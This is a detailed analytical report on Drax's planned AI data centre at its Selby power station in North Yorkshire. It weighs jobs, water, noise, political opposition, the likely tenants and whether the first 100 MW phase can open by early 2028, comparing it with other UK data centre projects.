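The loss of Growth Zone status may matter less than it seems. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) describes research by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, on which the writer advised. When the government announced a zone in North East England in September 2025, it said the zone could attract up to £20bn. Officials later explained that this was the estimated extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Ten large data centres there had received planning permission six months before the announcement. The headline figure for Drax is also £20bn, and it too is what a full site would cost.

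### Jobs and the community fund

Gardiner says the project would protect "hundreds of jobs", but Drax has not published an exact number or explained how it reached the estimate. On its project page, Drax says the data centre "could protect and create" long-term jobs in the North, but does not separate existing jobs from new ones.

Phase 1 would not keep the power station open, so Gardiner's claim depends on the later phases. In February 2026, Drax began consulting on plans that put up to 350 jobs at risk across its operations in Britain and the United States.

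Judging by the forecast for Brookfield's Kentucky project, Phase 1 might create only about 33 permanent jobs. Local suppliers could gain more work, but if the power station closed and only a 100 MW data centre remained, the community would almost certainly have fewer jobs than it has now.

Drax and Brookfield also "expect to establish" a voluntary fund for nearby communities. They say it would be separate from Drax's existing grants and from any payments the council requires as a condition of planning permission. They have not said how large it would be, how long it would last or who would control it. If the government accepts the site as strategic, the partners will need to agree a plan for "substantial investment" with the local area. They might use the fund to meet that requirement, in which case it would no longer be entirely voluntary.

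### Water, noise and traffic

Drax has not published figures for the data centre's effect on its neighbours, so a planning application should be the first good evidence. As a rough estimate, a data centre cooled by evaporation might use 1.8 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. At that rate, Phase 1 would need about 1.2 billion litres a year, about as much as 10,000 homes. A closed-loop system, which the Covenant recommends, recirculates its water and would need far less, although it may use more electricity.

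The power station takes its cooling water from the River Ouse, and from April 2027 it is due to generate less than half as much electricity as it did in 2025. Its cooling towers would then evaporate less water, and the saving would probably be more than ten times the water Phase 1 could use. Extra generation for Phase 2 would reduce that saving.

Noise could be more noticeable than it is today, because cooling fans run day and night and the power station, itself a large source of noise, will be idle for much of the summer. The council could set noise limits at the nearest homes. It restricted working hours at the ash mound and could not do the same for the data centre, but it could limit when the operator tests the diesel generators.

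Traffic would be heaviest during construction, which may overlap with the ash extraction. According to Willis, that scheme could extract up to 1.175 million tonnes a year and may continue until 2045. At that rate, if all the ash left by road in 28-tonne loads, it would fill about 42,000 lorries a year. Residents who objected to the ash scheme worried about dust, noise and lighting, and some may raise the same concerns about the data centre.

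### Political support and opposition

The clearest local political support came through the Growth Zone bid. David Skaith, the mayor, promoted the bid, and North Yorkshire Council was a partner. The council would also decide the planning application. English councils commonly both encourage development and rule on it, but the committee must judge the application on planning grounds, and its members would be wise not to commit themselves beforehand.

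Support for the bid is also weaker evidence of support for the current plan, because the bid promised carbon capture and the November 2026 announcement gives no date for it.

Two MPs from outside the area criticised an earlier version of the plan in May 2026. Labour's Alex Sobel called it "ludicrous", and the Liberal Democrat Pippa Heylings promised to raise it with the energy secretary, according to Byline Times (2026). Their objections would apply at least as strongly to Phases 2 and 3.

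### What the campaigners want

The main local opponent is the Stop Burning Trees Coalition, an alliance of groups that want to close wood-burning power stations. In its petition, *Stop Drax, Stop Dirty Data Centres!*, the coalition accuses Drax of using political support for data centres to escape the government's promise to scale the station back, and asks people to oppose "big tech's dangerous deals with dirty energy".

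The campaigners have a strong argument about the promise. When ministers announced the new subsidy in February 2025, Michael Shanks, the energy minister, told Parliament that Drax would operate less than half as often as before. He gave a maximum load factor of 27%, the share of its full-power output that the station would produce. If Drax supplied 500 MW to a data centre as well as its full subsidised output, the load factor would be about 46%. Shanks was describing subsidised generation, so Drax could exceed 27% without breaking its contract. But someone who heard his statement would have expected the station to burn much less wood than it would with Phase 2.

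The 106 groups that signed the August letter include Greenpeace UK, Friends of the Earth and NRDC, as well as organisations in Canada, Estonia, Latvia and the American South, where Drax gets its pellets. They raise the emissions dispute and damage to forests, and say pollution from pellet mills harms the health of nearby communities, many of which are poor and have large Black populations. A planning committee in Yorkshire would probably give little weight to pollution in Mississippi or Louisiana, but a tenant with a public policy on its suppliers might take it more seriously.

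Green Alliance (2025), an environmental think tank, warned that a data centre contract might leave Drax's wood sourcing "entirely unregulated". The warning came before Drax signed its new subsidy contract, which applies sustainability rules to all the biomass the station burns. The sourcing will therefore not be entirely unregulated before April 2031, but it could be afterwards unless the government introduces new rules.

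Some of the opposition concerns AI itself. A student who campaigned at York told Harrison-Broninski that many students feared AI would take entry-level work and leave fewer jobs for graduates. Neither better forestry standards nor carbon capture would satisfy these students.

Campaigners have also tried to discourage potential customers. In May 2026, 77 organisations wrote to 108 data centre companies asking them not to buy power from Drax or build on its land, according to Biofuelwatch's *Open Letter to data centre companies* (2026). Merry Dickinson of the Stop Burning Trees Coalition said in Biofuelwatch's press release that anyone building data centres should avoid Drax "at all costs". Brookfield and Radiant announced their partnership with Drax less than six months later, and by early December neither they nor Qai had announced any plan to withdraw. The letter may still influence the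 companies Radiant approaches as tenants, and Phase 1 cannot go ahead without a tenant.

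## Can the first phase find a tenant and open by early 2028?

Phase 1 has a reasonable chance of finding a tenant, because few British sites can offer 100 MW within a few years. But it is unlikely to open in the first quarter of 2028. In early December 2026, that quarter was 13 to 16 months away, and Drax had not announced a tenant, a planning application or a decision to build. If the partners sign a customer in 2027, Phase 1 is more likely to open in 2029.

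### How the date has moved

In December 2025 Drax said a data centre could operate at the site "as soon as 2027". By November 2026 its target was the first quarter of 2028. The Reuters headline *Drax Plans to Turn Coal-Era Power Station Into Data Centre by 2027* (2025) made the earlier date sound firmer than it was.

"As soon as 2027" could mean January or December, so the delay is anywhere from a few weeks to 15 months. The work completed so far is a better guide. In December 2025, Data Centre Review's *Drax outlines 100MW data centre plan at Selby power station* warned that the timetable would depend on the planning route, the technical design and the economics. A year later, Drax has found partners willing to consider paying, but it has not published a design or announced a planning application. In July it aimed to apply by the end of 2026.

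Drax has also missed dates on simpler projects. In December 2025 it expected to take control of Hirwaun, a new gas-fired plant in Wales, by the end of March 2026. The plant was already built and in final tests, but it did not start operating until May.

### What has to happen before opening

The durations below are rough estimates for a site of this size.

| Step | Typical time | Can it overlap with other steps? |
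|---|---|---|
| Planning permission | 4 to 9 months from application | Yes, with network approval and the tenant search |
| Network approval | 3 to 12 months, or years if the grid needs major works | Yes, with planning and the tenant search |
| Tenant's contract | 6 to 12 months of negotiation | Yes, but the tenant will want to see progress on power and planning |
| Final investment decisions | 1 to 3 months | Hardly, because they depend on the three steps above |
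| Electrical equipment | 1 to 2 years for generators and switchgear, 2 to 4 for large transformers | Yes, if someone pays before the investment decisions |
| Construction | 12 to 24 months | Yes, with equipment deliveries |
| Installing and testing the computers | 3 to 6 months | Partly, if the halls open one at a time |

To open all of Phase 1 by the end of March 2028, the partners would need finished buildings by about the end of December 2027, leaving three months to install and test the computers. Even a quick 12-month build would have to start at the beginning of January 2027, and the council could not decide an application by then.

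If Drax applied at the end of December 2026 and the council took 16 weeks, permission would come in late April. The partners could start building in May if they already had a tenant, network approval and the money. If nothing went wrong after that, the full site would open in August 2028, about five months late.

On a more ordinary timetable, the site would open later, around the end of September 2029. Drax might apply for permission in February 2027 and get it in August. The partners might sign a tenant and make their investment decisions by the end of that year. Construction would then take 18 months, and installation and testing another three.

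Builders can work much faster than this. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI got its first Colossus data centre in Memphis running in 122 days. But xAI moved into an empty factory and used temporary gas turbines for some of its power. Drax has described only "land identified" at the power station. Factory-made modules could shorten the work there, though the site would still need foundations, cooling and a high-voltage supply.

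The partners could save more time by ordering equipment and preparing the site before they have a tenant, but this conflicts with Brookfield's policy of not committing capital speculatively. Drax could pay for some early work itself, but its half-year results do not suggest that it planned to do much in 2026. It expected to spend about £100m on growth that year, and listed batteries, hydroelectric upgrades and gas turbines as the projects.

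The choice of tenant also affects the design. A tenant that wants Nvidia's newest racks may need stronger floors, different cooling and more power per row than one that wants ordinary cloud servers. Drax can get permission for the outside of a building before it knows the tenant, but designing the inside in detail before then is risky.

### Could part of it open on time?

The partners could meet their target by opening only part of phase 1. Phase 1 is "up to" 100 MW, and Drax says phasing would let it add capacity "in line with customer demand". A developer would normally divide 100 MW between several halls, so the partners could open one 20 MW hall in March 2028 and finish the others over the next year.

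Opening a single hall first is the most plausible way to get close to the target. On the fast timetable above, that hall might open in spring 2028. It would be useful to a customer, and it would be fair to call the site operational. But the hall would provide only a fifth of the advertised capacity, and it would need nearly all the same approvals as the full site.

### What happened at Loughton

The closest recent comparison is a data centre costing about £2bn that the British company Nscale plans to build in Loughton, Essex. Nscale and Microsoft announced plans in September 2025 for 50 MW of AI capacity, with room for 90 MW, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). Nscale was to install 23,040 Nvidia chips for Microsoft's cloud service.

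The site was due to open in 2026. Nscale then moved the date to early 2027 to get newer Nvidia chips, according to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands*. Verdict, a business news site, gives the revised date as the second quarter.

The electricity supply was the larger problem. Nscale expected a connection by the end of 2026, but learned it would not get one until the 2030s. In October 2026 the BBC reported that Microsoft had ended its involvement (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). The trade publication DCD also reported the withdrawal and described Microsoft as the site's would-be anchor tenant (*Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*).

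Microsoft declined to comment, and EconoTimes notes that Reuters did not identify a reason for the withdrawal. Neither Microsoft nor Nscale has publicly attributed it to the grid delay, but that is the obvious inference, since the two pieces of news came out together and Nscale called the problem an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue".

What happened at Loughton could help Drax find a tenant. Microsoft evidently wanted AI computing in Britain, and the 23,040 chips it was expecting fall within the 18,000 to 25,500 that Phase 1 might hold. Microsoft has pledged to invest $30bn in Britain between 2025 and 2028, part of which it had set aside for Loughton. A site in Yorkshire would not face a problem specific to London's grid.

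But a year ago Loughton was further along than Drax is now, with a famous customer and an expected connection date. It also has planning permission, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*. It was still delayed by several years when the connection fell through. Drax has better equipment on its own land, but a tenant there has no firm guarantee of power either until the grid operator approves the import.

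Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking at other sources of power. It is reportedly talking to Bloom Energy about fuel cells, which would generate electricity on site from natural gas. Brookfield has a $25bn programme with Bloom, so it could in principle try the same at Drax if the grid supply were late. That would add cost and emissions, and probably lead to another dispute over planning permission.

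### The record at other sites

| Site | Announced | Expected opening or first use | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton, Essex | 2025 | 2026, then the first half of 2027 | Not open, no grid supply until the 2030s |
| Stargate UK, Blyth and Cobalt Park | September 2025 | First chips in early 2026 | OpenAI has paused the project |
| Cottam, Nottinghamshire | September 2025 | No firm date | Depends on new nuclear reactors |
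| Waltham Cross, Hertfordshire | January 2024 | 2025 | Open since September 2025 |

Stargate UK was a plan by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to run its models on Nscale's computers in Britain. OpenAI halted it in April 2026 because of high energy costs and regulation, according to The Independent's *OpenAI halts plans for ‘Stargate’ data centre project in England* (2026). The company said it was waiting for "the right conditions" for a long-term investment. Verdict reports that OpenAI and Nscale were still in commercial discussions, so the project may return.

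Blyth, in Northumberland, also shows how hard it can be to reuse power station land. Its coal-fired station closed in 2001. The start-up Britishvolt later chose part of the site for a £3.8bn battery factory, partly because of the strong grid connection, but the company collapsed in January 2023 after failing to raise enough money or win firm orders. The American investment firm Blackstone then bought the land for data centres. Drax has a better-funded partner than Britishvolt had, but it also needs customers.

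The energy companies Holtec and EDF and the property company Tritax want to build data centres at Cottam, another former coal station, and power them with small modular reactors, nuclear reactors made largely in factories. Barber and Kaltsas-Walker write in *UK-US Tech Partnership*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, that such sites are attractive because they have grid connections, industrial land and neighbours who are used to power generation. Drax has all of these too. Its advantage over Cottam is that Phase 1 can run on grid power, whereas the Cottam plan relies on a type of reactor that nobody has yet built in Britain.

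Google's data centre at Waltham Cross shows that large projects in Britain can finish on time. Google announced the $1bn project in January 2024 and opened it about 20 months later. But Google had owned the land since 2020, and it did not need a tenant because it was building for itself. If Drax's partners began building in May 2027 and took 20 months, they would finish in January 2029.

These examples are too few and too varied to give a reliable rate of success. Worldwide figures are more encouraging. Sifted, a technology news site, cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 26% of data centre capacity was delayed in 2025. The firm thought that 30% to 50% of the capacity expected in 2026 could be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages or local opposition. Many projects therefore open on time, but those due within a year are usually already under construction.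 The Drax project is at an earlier stage, so more could still delay it.

### Who could take 100 MW?

The earlier estimates put the cost of chips, buildings and electricity for Phase 1 at about £530m a year, or £2.65bn over five years, before interest, staff and profit. Few potential tenants could sign a contract of that size and convince a lender that they would pay.

The large cloud companies are the strongest candidates. According to Ingham, Nscale has agreements with Microsoft worth $44bn that run until 2033, so Microsoft is willing to rent computing from a young company on this scale. But the projects the two are still pursuing are in Norway, Portugal and the United States, so Microsoft can meet at least some of its needs elsewhere if British sites are late or expensive.

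Google and Amazon could also use 100 MW, but both design their own AI chips and would probably want to install them. Phase 1 would then be much cheaper to finance, though Radiant would have a smaller business there if it were only letting a building.

AI laboratories often rent the large amounts of computing they need from other companies. OpenAI's pause of its Stargate UK project is a bad sign for Drax because price was one of its two main complaints, and Phase 1 would buy power from the same expensive grid. National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* reports that Britain's industrial electricity prices were already the highest in Europe. Electricity for Phase 1 would cost £150m a year in Yorkshire, against about £57m in the United States, making the total annual cost of £530m roughly a fifth higher than that of the same site in America.

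A laboratory might pay that premium to serve British customers whose data must stay in the country, or because it could not get enough computing elsewhere. It is less likely to do so to train its largest models. National Technology News reports that ministers have acknowledged Britain is unlikely to become a leading destination for such training.

The British government is a plausible customer for part of the site. Its public computing budget of at most £2bn would not cover all of Phase 1 for five years, but it could rent a tenth of the site for about £53m a year. A government contract would reassure lenders and give Drax's claims about "sovereign" AI more substance.

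Radiant could instead combine several smaller customers, such as banks, telecoms companies and hospitals. Sean writes that Phase 1 "targets commercial customers", which would allow for this. But it would be difficult to do in time, because ten customers taking 10 MW each would mean ten negotiations, and lenders might want most of the contracts signed before they provided any money.

In mid-November 2026, Drax still listed "an acceptable tenant" among the outstanding conditions on its project page. Press coverage of its investor presentation later that month did not name one. The lack of a named tenant is only weak evidence about the chances of finding one, since negotiations of this size are normally secret and Radiant had only just joined the project publicly.

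### Does the 6 GW aim mean there is demand?

Drax supports its case with the government's aim of 6 GW of data centres by 2030. The number comes from the government's 2025 plan for computing, which forecast that Britain would need at least that much capacity suitable for AI. The government estimated that all data centres in Britain had a combined capacity of roughly 1.6 GW in 2024.

If about 2 GW is operating now, Britain needs another 4 GW by the end of 2030. That would take 40 projects the size of Phase 1, or nearly one opening every month for four years. Barber and Kaltsas-Walker cite the construction researchers Barbour ABI, who expected UK capacity to grow by only 20% by 2030. That would leave the country with about 2 GW, a third of what the government wants.

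A shortage would help Drax, because a company that had to be in Britain would have few alternatives. But the 6 GW is a forecast of what the country needs, and nobody has promised to rent it. If British electricity stays expensive, some expected customers may buy computing abroad, so few might be left waiting for space even if the country missed its aim.

The connection queue is a poor measure of demand for the same reason. Data centres make up about 73 GW of the queue according to EconoTimes's account of the figures Ofgem published in July 2026, and at least 80 GW according to Ingham's. Both amounts are more than 12 times the government's aim and far more than developers could find tenants for.

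Ofgem has proposed a fee of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt to discourage speculative projects. Developers would pay when they accept a connection offer and get the money back when the site receives power. For a new 100 MW connection, that would be £24m to £71m. Brookfield could afford this easily, but many smaller developers could not. If they left the queue, Drax would have fewer rivals, but those that remained might get power sooner, which would weaken Drax's main selling point.

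Sites in AI Growth Zones will also have an advantage on price, because the government plans to offer them relief on energy costs from 2027. Drax is not in a zone. Each £10/MWh of relief would save a 100 MW site up to about £9m a year. Even so, the zones at Culham in Oxfordshire and in North Wales had not yet secured private investment partners, according to Verdict, whereas Drax already has a prospective funder without the relief.

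### Which date does the evidence support?

The partners have good reasons to think they can move faster than most developers. Drax owns the land and has transformers on it. Stan reports that it is already working with the grid operator. Brookfield can raise the money, and Nvidia has agreed to supply Radiant with chips. Phase 1 doesn't need the government's consent under the subsidy contract, so the dispute over direct supply should not hold it up.

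These advantages shorten some steps, but the partners still have to get permission, sign a tenant and put up a building, in that order. They would have to complete almost every step in the shortest plausible time to open even one hall by the end of March 2028. The chance of one hall opening by then is perhaps one in ten, and the chance of the full 100 MW is close to zero.

Radiant also has a reason to be careful about what it promises, because operators sometimes have to compensate customers if computing capacity is late, as Sifted points out. At £530m a year, a six-month delay would affect about £265m of service. A tenant that had seen Loughton lose its connection would probably ask for strong protection against delays, and Radiant might prefer a later date to the risk of paying compensation.

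The second half of 2028 is possible if Drax applies by the end of January 2027 and Radiant signs a customer by the summer. The middle of the range is 2029, which allows for ordinary delays to planning, contracts and construction. If the old transformers are unsuitable and nobody has ordered replacements, or if the grid operator requires major works, Phase 1 could easily slip to 2030 or later. Some customers would still want it then, but they might have other British sites to choose from.
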